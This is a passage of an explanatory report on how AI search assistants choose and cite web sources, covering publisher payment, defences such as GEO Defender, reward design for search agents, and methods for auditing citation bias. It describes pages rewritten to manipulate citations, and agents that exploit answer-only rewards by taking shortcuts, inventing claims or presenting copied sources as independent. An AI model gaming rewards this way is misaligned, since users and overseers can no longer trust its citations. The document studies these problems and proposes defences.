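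The platform also has to decide how much each source contributed. *MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a method based on the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result. The method adds the sources one at a time in every possible order and credits each with the average improvement it brings. Suppose a magazine's test contributes 60 points to an answer and a hospital's guide contributes 40, with no overlap. The magazine gets 60% of the payment. If a review site copies the magazine's results, only the one added first improves the answer, so each gets 30% on average. With five copies, the magazine gets 10%. A platform that pays by contribution therefore has to identify the original first to avoid rewarding copying.

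Some AI search engines promise to pay publishers, and some infrastructure companies let websites charge AI crawlers for access. *MaxShapley* describes the payment rules as opaque, with no clear evidence that they depend on how relevant a source is to the answer.

Licensing deals can also affect which sources an assistant cites. A deal may give the assistant the full text of articles that it could otherwise access only in part, so it might cite the publisher more often even if nobody intended that. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing the change in the publisher's citation rate after the deal with the change over the same period for similar publishers that had no deal.

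Paying publishers for each citation creates the opposite incentive, because it gives the assistant's maker a reason to avoid them. If citing the magazine costs the maker 2 cents and citing ErgoChair's own page costs nothing, the maker saves $2 million by citing ErgoChair instead in 100 million answers. A fixed share of revenue, as in the sharing model, avoids this problem because the maker pays the same total whichever sources the assistant cites. Each source's share would still depend on how much the assistant used it.

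### Publishers' disputes with Google

Publishers have also turned to courts and competition authorities. *MaxShapley* mentions several lawsuits against AI search companies over reduced traffic and lost revenue. Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, filed one against Google in September 2025. In late August 2026, *Judge Questions Google AI, Spam Update Fallout* (Southern, 2026) reported that a judge had questioned Google's AI in a dispute with publishers, though a judge's questions don't decide a case.

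Xu and colleagues note that the European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority have both targeted Google's AI Overviews. In December 2025 the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google uses publishers' content in its AI answers without paying them fairly or letting them refuse without losing their place in search. In January 2026 the British authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews.

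A right to refuse would strengthen publishers' bargaining position, since Google would have to offer them something to stay. But if the talks failed, that right could make the answers worse. A magazine that depends on visitors for income has good reason to withhold its chair tests, while ErgoChair would not withhold its product page. If enough magazines opted out, the AI Overview would have to rely more on companies that sell the chairs.

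## Training an assistant to judge sources

A company that wants its assistant to weigh a chair maker's claims sensibly can change the model's instructions, the reranker that picks what the model reads, or the model's own training. Instructions are the easiest to try and to undo. In each case, the result depends on what the company sets the system to prefer. GEO Defender has the most striking results, but what it is set to prefer is questionable.

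### Rules in the instructions

When testers found Anthropic's research agents choosing content farms, the company tried the easiest fix, adding rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' prompts. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying this "helped resolve this issue". Anthropic gave no before-and-after figures with that remark and didn't say whether the agents also began to skip good pages.

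Anthropic also published some example prompts from the system. One tells search agents to watch for marketing language, unnamed sources and cherry-picked data, and to report such problems to the lead agent instead of presenting the results as fact. It also tells them never to use the tool for evaluating source quality, because it is broken.

Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026) reports that a language model graded the agents' work on source quality, among other things, but people noticed the content farms. Anthropic recommends starting with about 20 test questions. That is enough to notice a large improvement, but too few to measure a small one or a rare side effect.

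Two later experiments suggest that telling a model to be careful has either too little effect or too much. Li and colleagues tested a fixed warning on searches in which they had rewritten one of ten pages to attract citations. The warning asked the model to consider whether a page's wording seemed designed to get it selected, to prefer claims that other pages supported, and not to cite a page just for being polished. Across five models, the average share of answers citing the rewritten page fell only from 50.3% to 47.0%.

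GPT-5.5 responded more strongly to the warning, and its share fell from 45.5% to 36.4%. But it also cited fewer of the other pages. Without the warning, it cited 89.7% as many of them as when nothing had been rewritten, and with the warning, it cited 71.7% as many. This is over-filtering, since the warning made the model less likely to cite pages in general, not only the rewritten ones.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, studied models that check claims against evidence from sources labeled as high or low trust. They swapped the labels and left the evidence unchanged. They argued that the verdict should stay the same and that the model should express any doubt by lowering its confidence or asking for more evidence. Stating this rule in the prompt made verdicts change more often in 14 of 15 comparisons. For one small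 model, the share of confident verdicts that changed rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Most of those changes were to or from "not enough information". The same prompt advised the models not to commit when they had only low-trust evidence, so they may have applied that advice too broadly.

### Teaching a reranker to demote rewritten pages

Li and colleagues built GEO Defender, which combines a retrained reranker with written lessons for the model. To build and test it, they took 100 questions and retrieved ten web pages for each. They chose one page per question and rewrote it separately with each of seven optimization methods, keeping its facts. They used 36 cases for training, from twelve questions and three of the methods, and 616 for testing, from the other 88 questions and all seven methods.

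The reranker learns from triples of an original page d⁺, its optimized rewrite dᵃ, and another relevant page dᵇ from the same search. It should rank both d⁺ and dᵇ above dᵃ. If it compared rewrites only with their own originals, it might learn quirks of those pairs.

The reranker gives each page d a score s(q, d) for the question q. A formula turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, which the researchers call the ranking policy:

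π(d) = exp(s(q, d)) / (sum of exp(s(q, d′)) over all candidate pages d′)

The policy π₀ comes from the reranker before training, and π_θ comes from the reranker after it, where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. The residual r measures how much training has moved a page:

r(d) = log(π_θ(d) / π₀(d))

It is positive if training promoted the page and negative if training demoted it. Here is an invented example with only three pages:

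| Page | Share before training | Share after training | Residual r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, d⁺ | 30% | 45% | 0.41 |
| Optimized rewrite, dᵃ | 50% | 25% | −0.69 |
| Other relevant page, dᵇ | 20% | 30% | 0.41 |

For a page w that should beat a page l, the preference loss is

loss(w, l) = −log σ(β × [r(w) − r(l)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. Training adjusts the reranker to reduce the loss. Before training, every residual is zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. In the example, the original's residual ends up 1.10 higher than the rewrite's, and the loss falls to 0.640.

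A consistency term, (r(d⁺) − r(dᵇ))², discourages the reranker from treating the two unedited pages differently. In the table both have a residual of 0.41, so the term is zero. If training had instead raised the original to 60% and cut the other page to 15%, the term would be 0.96. This helps preserve the reranker's earlier judgment of which unedited page is more relevant. The full loss, averaged over the training triples, is

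1.10 × loss(d⁺, dᵃ) + 0.90 × loss(dᵇ, dᵃ) + 0.15 × (r(d⁺) − r(dᵇ))²

### A library of written lessons

The reranker passes the top five of the ten pages to the model, and some rewritten pages still get through. To deal with those, GEO Defender adds a library of lessons to the model's instructions. Each lesson describes a warning sign, the signs that a page is fine after all, and when the lesson applies. It then tells the model to use the page, keep it as a fallback or ignore it. A lesson might read: "Be wary of a page with a statistic in every paragraph and no sources. If it links to its own data, use it normally." (This one is invented.)

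The library of lessons starts empty. The model answers the training questions, and the researchers sort its answers into successes and failures. An answer fails if it relies on the rewritten page or discards useful honest ones. A language model then compares the two groups and proposes lessons to add, refine, merge or remove, and a simple program checks that each change is valid. The first lessons come from six cases and are revised using three batches of ten, after which the library stays fixed.

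The method doesn't retrain the model that answers the questions, so operators can use it with models they don't control. Lessons learned with one model also carry over to others. When Li and colleagues gave each of the five models the libraries learned with the others, between 4.1% and 9.1% of answers cited the rewritten page.

### Results with and without each part

The last column below compares citations of the nine other pages with all the pages the model cited when no page had been rewritten. It can be under 100% even without a defence, because the model can no longer cite the original version of the rewritten page.

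| Models | Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Citations of other pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Average of five | Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Average of five | Fixed warning | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| Average of five | GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Retrained reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Lessons only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
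| GPT-5.5 | GEO Defender | 5.0% | 86.7% |

The reranker and the lessons keep the rewritten page out of GPT-5.5's answers about equally well, but the lessons also remove far more honest citations. Adding the lessons to the reranker cuts citations of the rewritten page from 10.1% to 5.0% and lowers the figure in the last column by 12 points. An operator worried about over-filtering might reasonably use the reranker alone.

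The defence also worked against the four rewriting methods not used in training, though less evenly against two of them. GPT-5.5 compared the answers produced with the defence to answers based on the unaltered pages. It rated about a quarter of them better and a quarter worse, so the average quality barely changed.

### A penalty on a style of editing

GEO Defender learned to penalize a style of editing. The rewrites kept their facts, so these results don't show that it can detect false claims. In the training data, a page counts as an attack because someone ran an optimization method on it. If ErgoChair used the same method to state its real seat depth more clearly, the reranker would probably demote its page too.

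Li and colleagues did not test honest pages edited by the same methods. They define every rewritten page as an attack, and the 94.1% counts only the other nine pages, so it does not cover honest publishers who optimize. The data also contain no pages that a model reworded without optimizing them. The reranker may partly have learned to recognize machine-edited prose, as did some of the detectors that Chu and colleagues tested.

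A fair defence would remove only the advantage that a page gains from its presentation. Whether GEO Defender does this is unclear, because the researchers don't report how often the models cited the same page before the rewrite. The ordinary reranker put the rewritten page in the top five in 345 of 616 cases, or 56%, compared with 50% expected for a page picked at random, so the rewrite may have given the page little advantage at that stage.

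Suppose the models had cited the original in 40% of answers. An assistant that ignored presentation would cite the rewrite in 40% too. If the rate fell to 6.2% instead, the publisher would be penalized for editing the page at all, and an honest chair maker would get more citations by leaving its page vague.

The penalty also makes less sense as optimization spreads. Each test search had one rewritten page among ten. If nine of ten chair makers optimize and the reranker lowers all nine scores by the same amount, the order among the nine doesn't change. The tenth page moves up because nobody optimized it, and it could be a careful review or a page that its owner abandoned years ago. A model trained to ignore optimized pages would then have almost nothing to cite.

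Sellers can also adapt. *RLRF* (2025) used feedback from a ranking system to train software agents that wrote pages for simulated ranking contests. The trained agents consistently beat untrained ones. A seller who could see how a defended reranker ordered pages might train an agent against it in the same way.

### The same treatment for plain and optimized pages

An operator could instead train the system so that presentation makes no difference. The reranker would learn from the same triples to give the original and the rewrite equal scores instead of putting the rewrite last. The model that writes the answer could learn something similar through consistency training, which researchers have so far tested mainly on other kinds of distraction.

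*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts. One asks a question plainly, and the other adds something irrelevant, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. The researchers train the model to give the second prompt the same answer it gave to the plain one. In a variant, they train the model's internal activations to match instead of its answers.

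Both versions made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with a user's mistake, and training on the words did so without lowering scores on a test of general knowledge. The model has to supply its own training answers, because answers from an older model usually gave worse results. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compared four such methods on five models, again looking at agreement with users and attempts to get around safety rules.

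For web pages, the pair would be a plain version and an optimized version of ErgoChair's page, both with the same facts. The model would answer a question from the plain version, then learn to give the same answer and citations when it reads the optimized one. Someone would have to check that the facts match, because if the optimized version adds something true and useful, such as the seat depth, the answer should change.

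A more serious limit is that consistency training spreads the model's existing behavior without adding new skill, as Irpan and colleagues acknowledge. If the model already accepts the plain page's claim that its product is "the best chair for back pain", training will make it accept the polished version just as readily.

Su and colleagues addressed the problem of judging sources more directly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. They found that the share of an 8-billion-parameter model's confident verdicts that changed when a source's trust label was swapped rose from 10.5% to 15.0% after ordinary training on fact-checking, although the score did not depend on the labels. The training data may explain this. The evidence refuted every training claim with a low-trust source, so the label helped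 predict the right verdict.

The researchers then trained the models on each claim twice, once with its labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six settings for a 4-billion-parameter model, but had no detectable effect on the larger model. Assistants use much larger models than either, so it's unclear whether the method would help them.

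Training an assistant to ignore all source labels when it judges a claim would also be wrong for shopping questions. The source matters a lot for "this is the best chair" but hardly at all for "the seat lowers to 40 cm", so the training pairs would need to include both kinds of claim.

They would also need to vary the source and the style separately. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) varies only the source, giving models equally plausible conflicting facts from, for example, a newspaper, a government or a social media user. To vary the style, they would keep the source fixed and make the writing more or less persuasive.

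### Rewards for answers that prove correct

When researchers train search agents by reinforcement learning, they often give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches a known correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists Search-R1 as an example. This reward is attractive for teaching agents to judge sources because a correct answer drawn from an ugly but accurate page scores higher than a wrong one drawn from a fluent but false page.

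An agent can reach the right answer while handling its sources badly. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, describe four responses that all correctly answer "1945". One cites two independent sources, another cites three copies of the same source, a third ignores a source that disagrees, and the last cites a conflicting source as if it agreed. All four earn the full reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) similarly finds that rewarding only the final answer lets agents exploit shortcuts and make up claims along the way.

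Many questions, such as which chair is best, also have no answer key, but parts of an answer can be checked later. A shop's records can show whether the assistant gave the right price, and a magazine's one-year test can show whether the armrests loosened. Training rewards based on these checks would arrive slowly and cover only a few of the claims an assistant makes.

An artificial web avoids the wait because its builders know what is true. Shah and Ozgur suggest training models on misleading search results and penalizing confident errors, but they tested neither idea. One standard way to penalize confident errors is

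reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the probability that the assistant gives its own answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. An assistant that is 90% sure the armrests will hold earns 0.99 if they do and 0.19 if they don't. At 60%, it would earn 0.84 or 0.64. Believing one unconfirmed page too firmly therefore becomes expensive.

Training on an artificial web can also teach a model bad habits. In the web that Shah and Ozgur built, several independent articles support each true claim, while a false claim typically appears in only one. A model trained there could do well by siding with the majority, which would leave it vulnerable to fake agreement. Such agreement swayed many of the models that Chen, Ren and colleagues tested. The training would need to include cases in which copies of a false claim outnumber the one honest test.

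Training would also need cases in which the new information is right. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding a model for following whatever passage it receives teaches a different behavior from rewarding it for rejecting misleading ones. The paper recommends tests that pair the same question with true updates, plausible false updates and insufficient evidence. A model trained on only one of these conditions could score well by always believing or always doubting what it reads.

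### Rewards for tracing claims to their origin

A reward can also depend on how the assistant used its evidence. Zhao and colleagues designed one that checks an answer in order:

1. The main claim cites a relevant page.
2. At least two cited pages support it.
3. Those pages go back to at least two independent origins.
4. The answer notices any disagreement among the sources.
5. It claims no more and no less than agreeing sources support, or says which sources disagree.
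6. If sources disagree, it weighs their authority, date and internal consistency.

The label is the number of the first check that the answer fails, or 7 if it passes them all, and the reward is (label − 1)/6. Suppose an answer calls the ErgoChair the best and cites four review sites that copied the company's announcement. It fails the third check and earns (3 − 1)/6, or 0.33. An answer that cites two independent tests and explains where they disagree could earn 1.

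Copied support is common. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, examined 256 answers from its assistant Yuanbao that had passed a check for correctness. They found that 33.2% cited several pages with a single origin.

The team trained a small model to apply the six checks, and it gave the right label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. They then used this model to train another model to write answers from fixed search results, without rewarding it for being correct. A separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the answers to 512 questions. The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that reached at least the fifth check rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

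This shows that a model can learn to present its evidence better, but Zhao and colleagues stress that the label doesn't measure truth. Two independent testers can both be wrong. The search results were also fixed, so the model didn't learn to look for a second origin when it had found only one.

A model could also score higher by making copies look independent. To detect this, the researchers identified questions whose supporting pages all had one origin. No honest answer to these questions can get a label above 3, so a higher label means either the judge erred or the model learned to present copies as separate sources.

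The second check would penalize some good answers to ordinary shopping questions. ErgoChair's own page is the best source for its weight limit, but an answer that cites only that page earns 0.17. The reward would push the assistant to also cite a shop that copied the number, or to prefer products that many sites mention. An operator could avoid this by requiring independent sources for claims about quality and accepting one good source for specifications.

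Other projects check the link between an answer and its evidence more narrowly. *SOAR* (2026) combines a reward for the correct answer with one for matching the evidence source that the agent names. *STAMP* (2026) credits the search or reading step that first found the verified evidence, so an agent can learn which steps helped. *TRACER* (2026) is the strictest, giving no reward if any sentence lacks a real source that supports it. These rules discourage invented citations, but none checks whether the source is reliable. An answer that repeats ErgoChair's invented durability figure and links to ErgoChair's page could pass.

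### Graders who like confident answers

For questions without an answer key, developers often ask people or language models to compare two answers and then train the assistant to write more like the preferred one. The assistant learns whatever the graders reward, whether or not that was intended.

*Search Arena* (2025) analyzed which of two answers users preferred and whether the citations supported the claims. In a statistical model of these choices, irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones (0.27 versus 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

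Suppose graders open the links in one comparison out of ten and otherwise choose the answer that sounds more certain and has more links. An answer that confidently recommends the ErgoChair and links to six copied reviews would then beat a careful answer with two real tests 90% of the time. Enough of these comparisons would teach the assistant to collect links and drop its caveats. It may also learn to favour pages full of firm statements, since they are easier to turn into a firm answer. That might help explain why models tend to cite confidently worded pages, though nobody has shown that graders caused it.

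Training on preferences can change how a model cites, but it would pass on a bad preference as easily as a good one. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) used 6,000 human-labeled sentences to bring models closer to people's views on which statements need a citation.

Expert graders seem less impressed by a large number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited sources. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win if its citations were one standard deviation more diverse than its rival's, but 3.5 points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations. The questions were scientific, and people shopping for a chair may be less demanding.

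Four language models judged the same pairs of answers without access to the sources, and they favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. The same difference in diversity made an answer 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to win, depending on the model, compared with 1.8 points for the researchers. Some of the models also strongly favored longer answers. A list of links doesn't show whether four websites offer independent opinions or repeat the same one, so an answer can easily earn a reward for diversity by citing copies.

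Hou and colleagues told such judges to ignore length, but at least 97% of the judges' decisions stayed the same. Showing graders the cited passages and the origin of each claim would probably help more, since it gives them something other than style to judge. An operator could also include pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and give less weight to graders who keep choosing the more confident one.

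## Testing an assistant for bias toward optimized pages

An operator that retrains its assistant to judge sources needs to check whether the training worked, and publishers and regulators may not want to rely on the operator's own check. Counting citations isn't enough, because an optimized page's count can rise whether its style misled the assistant or the page became more useful.

### A definition of bias

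Suppose ErgoChair rewrites its page without changing any facts. The resulting presentation effect is only a raw gain, and an auditor can subtract the part of it that the page earned. Human readers get the same question and the same candidate pages as the assistant, and choose the ones they would use as sources. Half of them see the plain version of ErgoChair's page and half see the optimized one, and nobody tells them which they have. Then

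bias = (A₁ − A₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

where A is the share of answers in which the assistant cites the page, R is the share of readers who choose it, 0 marks the plain version and 1 the optimized one. Here are three invented results:

| Edit to the page | Assistant's citation rate | Readers who choose the page | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat depth moved to the first line | 40% → 50% | 40% → 49% | +1 point |
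| More confident tone | 40% → 48% | 40% → 41% | +7 points |
| Seat depth moved, assistant has a strict filter | 40% → 25% | 40% → 49% | −24 points |

The negative figure in the last row is over-filtering, and the same test would show whether GEO Defender does this to rewritten pages.

The readers choose pages instead of scoring them out of seven so that their selection rate can be subtracted from the assistant's citation rate. They should also choose about as many pages as the assistant cites, or the two rates won't be comparable.

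Keeping the facts the same in both versions takes some care because most GEO edits add material. If the optimized version has a new durability figure, the auditor can add the same figure to the plain version, but in a less prominent place.

The definition's weak point is that polish can sway readers too. Users in Search Arena liked irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. If a confident tone sways readers and the assistant equally, subtracting one preference from the other hides the bias. The auditor could instead give readers a task, such as choosing the chair that fits someone 155 cm tall, and count the gain as earned only if more of them answer correctly with the optimized page than with the original. This takes more work than asking for a preference, but it measures usefulness more directly.

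### Three designs

| Design | What the auditor controls | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired versions in a fixed context | Everything the model reads | The edit changed the model's choice | Whether a search would return the page |
| Test pages in a closed search index | The pages, the search tool and the model | The edit's total effect in that system, stage by stage | Whether commercial products behave the same way |
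| Repeated questions to live products | Only the questions | How often real products cite each page | Why they cite it |

The experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues is a good template for the fixed-context test. For each difference they tested, they took 20 reviews, had a model write four pairs of pages from each, and worded every question three ways. They showed each pair in both orders and ran every combination five times, for a total of 2,400 trials per difference. They wrote the model's search request and the search results themselves, without using a search engine. They checked 300 of the 1,440 pairs by hand for unintended differences and found none.

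Martinez grades evidence about GEO from A to E and gives fixed-context experiments an E because they reveal little about the live web. But they are the cleanest design for the narrower question of whether a model has a bias, since the auditor controls everything else the model reads.

A closed index, like the one Kim and colleagues built for SAGEO Arena, gets a D. It shows whether an edit helps or hurts at the search step, which the fixed context leaves out. An auditor should pick test pages from the whole range of ranks, not only from the top ten as in SAGEO Arena. Readers can't judge all 171,003 pages in the collection, so they would choose from a smaller pool that includes some pages just below the cut-off. The index also lets the auditor change how many competitors optimize. Martinez suggests treating 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pages, and also measuring the effect on the untreated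 ones.

Repeatedly questioning live products gets a B. It is the only one of the three designs that shows what users receive, but it can't establish bias by itself. If ChatGPT cites ErgoChair twice as often as Tarn, ErgoChair may have the better page. Even comparing pages from the same website leaves unmeasured differences, so researchers have to change a page to find a cause.

A publisher could do that by choosing at random which of its pages to edit and leaving the rest alone. Martinez reserves an A for such field trials and for comparisons nearly as strong, and found very few attempts. In one, Watanabe and Nakayashiki studied a website that had optimized some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT to those pages rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT itself grew. The researchers estimated that the edits themselves multiplied visits by 1.82, with an uncertainty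 range of 1.31 to 2.54. A placebo test based on timing gave a p-value of 0.16, so chance remains a plausible explanation.

### Order, names and placebo edits

An auditor has to randomize the order of the sources, because some models favour whichever source comes first. Two sources have only two possible orders, but four have 24 and eight have 40,320. Chen and Koudas avoided testing every order by rotating eight sources through eight positions, using only eight arrangements. Rotation keeps each source beside the same neighbours almost throughout, so a fresh random shuffle for every run is a little safer.

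Both versions of ErgoChair's page carry the same brand name, so the name can't explain a difference in their results, but it can hide the effect of an edit. If a model already cites a famous brand in 98% of answers, an edit can raise that rate by at most two percentage points. Replacing the real names with invented ones avoids this problem. Users ask about real brands, though, so the auditor should also run the test with the real names and report both results.

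A placebo edit shows how much of an optimized page's gain in citations comes from editing alone. A language model rewords the plain page without being told to attract citations. It keeps the facts the same, and also the length, because a longer page has more chances to match the question. If the placebo gains as much as the optimized version, the assistant probably favors machine-edited prose in general. The test can also include two identical copies of the plain page, where any difference in citation rates beyond chance points to a fault in the test.

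Auditors often use a language model to check that facts match or to grade answers. Martinez warns against letting one model write the edits, produce the answers and score them, because it may favour its own style. The judging model should come from a different model family and should not be told which version it is grading, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

### Test pages on the open web

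Putting test pages on the live web would let an auditor control the edit while still using the assistant's real search step. But other people could also be exposed to the test content. One assistant kept citing Liu and colleagues' false articles even after the articles were deleted. Zhang and colleagues avoided this risk by inserting their planted text only after the search.

A test for bias needs pages with false information less than a test of manipulation does, because it holds the facts fixed and those facts can be true. Even a page for an invented chair could waste a shopper's time, so it is better to use a real product whose maker agrees to have its own pages randomly edited and later restored. Rivals may still lose some citations during the test, which is a reason to keep it short and avoid subjects such as medicines.

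Researchers can also restrict the assistant's search to their own website. Wen and colleagues note that Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr did this in their study of manipulation. This method protects other users, but the test page competes only with pages that the researchers wrote.

### How much the sources change by themselves

The effect of editing a page is hard to see because an assistant's sources change even when nobody edits anything. Schulte and colleagues put 32 Swiss consumer questions to four AI search products every day for about six weeks. On average, the overlap between one day's sources and the next day's was between 0.34 and 0.42, depending on the product category. They interpret an overlap of 0.35 as about 65% of the sources changing, which overstates the turnover. If two lists of ten share five sources, they contain 15 distinct sources in total, so their overlap is 5/15,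 or 0.33, even though half of each list stayed the same.

Repeating a question within 24 hours gave almost the same overlap, so most of the daily change seems to come from randomness in the products rather than news on the web.

Sielinski (2026) came to the same view in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* after sending 200 questions about running gear to three products every ten minutes for four hours. In one sample from OpenAI's search product, Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of all citations and Runner's World 6.0%. The 95% uncertainty ranges were 5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%, so the sample doesn't show which site leads. Overlapping ranges don't prove a tie either, and an auditor should calculate the range for the difference between the two sites' shares.

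The two studies' results differ on which product is most consistent. In Schulte and colleagues' data, Gemini had the highest overlap between repeated runs, at 0.51, and ChatGPT the lowest, at 0.23. Sielinski found the highest overlap for Perplexity, at 0.50, and the lowest for Gemini, at about 0.30. The studies used different questions and collected the answers differently, so an auditor can't rely on either set of figures and has to run a pilot.

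The sources change over longer periods. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with several AI search products. Martinez reports that the page overlap over two months was 18% for AI Overviews and 45% for the ordinary results. In products where the researchers could set the model's randomness to zero, 9% to 28% of decisions still changed between repeated runs.

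Because of this drift, a before-and-after comparison can't isolate an edit's effect. In a fixed context or a closed index, the auditor can alternate between the original and edited pages within the same hour. On the live web, the auditor has to measure unedited pages over the same period to see how much the results would have changed without the edit.

Small changes in a question's wording can also change which websites an assistant cites. When Wen and colleagues reworded questions, the cited websites changed for 13% of the questions with GPT-4o, 83% with GPT-5.4, and a larger share with Gemini. They report no comparison with repeating the original wording, so some of these changes are probably due to chance variation between runs. Whatever the cause, a result from one wording may not hold for another.

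### Answers without citations

Schulte and colleagues attribute the lack of citations in 57.8% of ChatGPT runs to ChatGPT not searching. Chen and Koudas's results suggest that this explanation is mostly right. They replayed questions for which they had already collected answers. For questions where the model didn't search in the replay, 83% of the earlier answers lacked citations, compared with 7% for questions where it did search.

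A user who gets no link to ErgoChair's page doesn't see it, whatever the reason, so these answers belong in the denominator. Dropping them can even reverse a trend. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers before a model update and 1,000 after it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with any citation | 600 | 400 |
| Answers citing ErgoChair | 240 | 180 |
| ErgoChair's share of all answers | 24% | 18% |
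| ErgoChair's share of answers with citations | 40% | 45% |

Dropping the answers without citations would show a gain for ErgoChair, even though it lost a quarter of its citations. It can also distort a comparison of two versions of a page. If a pushy rewrite makes the model treat its sources as unreliable and answer from memory, those answers are part of the rewrite's effect. Vishwakarma and colleagues left out about 3.4% of their trials because the answer had no link or its first link led to neither page. These exclusions are too few to overturn their large effects, but they could matter for a small one.

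How often a product shows an AI answer, and how often that answer includes citations, depends on the product and the questions. In Chen and Koudas's main collection, 31% of ChatGPT's answers, 16% of Gemini's and 96% of Perplexity's had no citation. According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Google showed an AI Overview for 94.6% of questions that asked for a simple explanation, but for only 17.4% of Amazon shopping queries. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) handles missing AI answers well by dividing the number of AI answers by all the records collected. An auditor can then separately report how often the assistant searches and how often it cites the page being tested when it searches.

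### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in the citation rate from 40% to 45%. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of independent answers needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

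The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the power. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple the number.

Answers to the same question aren't independent. An assistant may cite ErgoChair nearly every time someone asks about short users and never when someone asks about gaming chairs, so the tenth answer to either question adds little. If m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them, the auditor has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7:

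| Answers per question | Questions per version | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 | 1,530 |
| 2 | 995 | 1,990 |
| 5 | 673 | 3,370 |
| 10 | 566 | 5,660 |
| 20 | 513 | 10,250 |

Repeating each question twenty times instead of ten nearly doubles the number of answers but reduces the number of questions needed by only 53. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore add questions before adding repeats.

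These numbers apply when each version is tested on a separate set of questions. Testing both versions on the same questions cancels out most of the differences between questions. In the best case, where the edit helps equally on every question, 1,530 × 0.7, or about 1,070 answers per version, would be enough. Real edits help more on some questions than others, so the number needed is usually between this and the figure in the table.

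Measuring bias takes more data than measuring the raw gain, because the readers' choices must be estimated too. Suppose readers choose the page 40% of the time in both versions, while the assistant's rate rises from 40% to 45%. Detecting that five-point bias takes about 3,040 independent answers and 3,040 independent reader judgments per version. Extra answers are easy to generate, but even an unlimited number would only reduce the reader judgments needed to about 1,510 per version.

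### Two published protocols

Martinez sets out a protocol for measuring the effect of editing a page. Before collecting data, the researcher fixes the main measure, the denominator, the exclusions and the smallest difference that would matter. The researcher then tests several products and subjects, using three to five wordings of each question, and repeats the tests both at short intervals and in more than one period. The tests include the unedited page and, where possible, a placebo of similar length, and the researcher randomizes or balances the order of sources. Errors and answers without citations count as results. The analysis treats answers to the same question as related, and the researcher keeps the raw answers so others can check them.

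Martinez suggests seven or eight repeats per question as a starting point, based on Schulte and colleagues' data. That number suits a marketer measuring how a brand does on one question, but the result can still mislead. If an assistant cites a page half the time, eight independent runs leave a standard error of 18 percentage points. The table above supports using fewer repeats per question when estimating an average over many questions.

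Wen and colleagues propose an audit of live products. The auditor draws questions from each subject or type of request, sends them to several products every day for two weeks, and then follows up weekly. The auditor uses the log to calculate each website's citation rate and share of all citations, how often it appears in the top position, and how long it stays. To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor repeatedly draws a new random sample of whole questions, so that related answers stay together, and recalculates the result.

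They estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 queries would cost roughly $50 to $300, though the low end covers only searches, not written answers. With GPT-5.4 writing the answers, their estimate is $325 to $975. At those prices, the example with ten repeats would cost about $370, since it needs 11,320 answers for the two versions.

Neither protocol has human readers judge which version is more useful, so neither measures bias as defined here. At an assumed 50 cents each, the 6,080 human judgments in the example would cost $3,040, about fifteen times as much as the same number of answers from GPT-5.4. Testing through a company's API, on which the model prices are based, may also miss features of the app most people use.

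### What only the company can supply

An outside tester who finds a bias often can't tell which part of the system causes it. The search tool may return the optimized page more often, the reranker may place it higher, or the model may select it after processing both versions. Each fault needs a different fix. To tell them apart, a tester needs the full list of candidate pages, their ranking scores, the passages that entered the context, and a record of what the filters removed.

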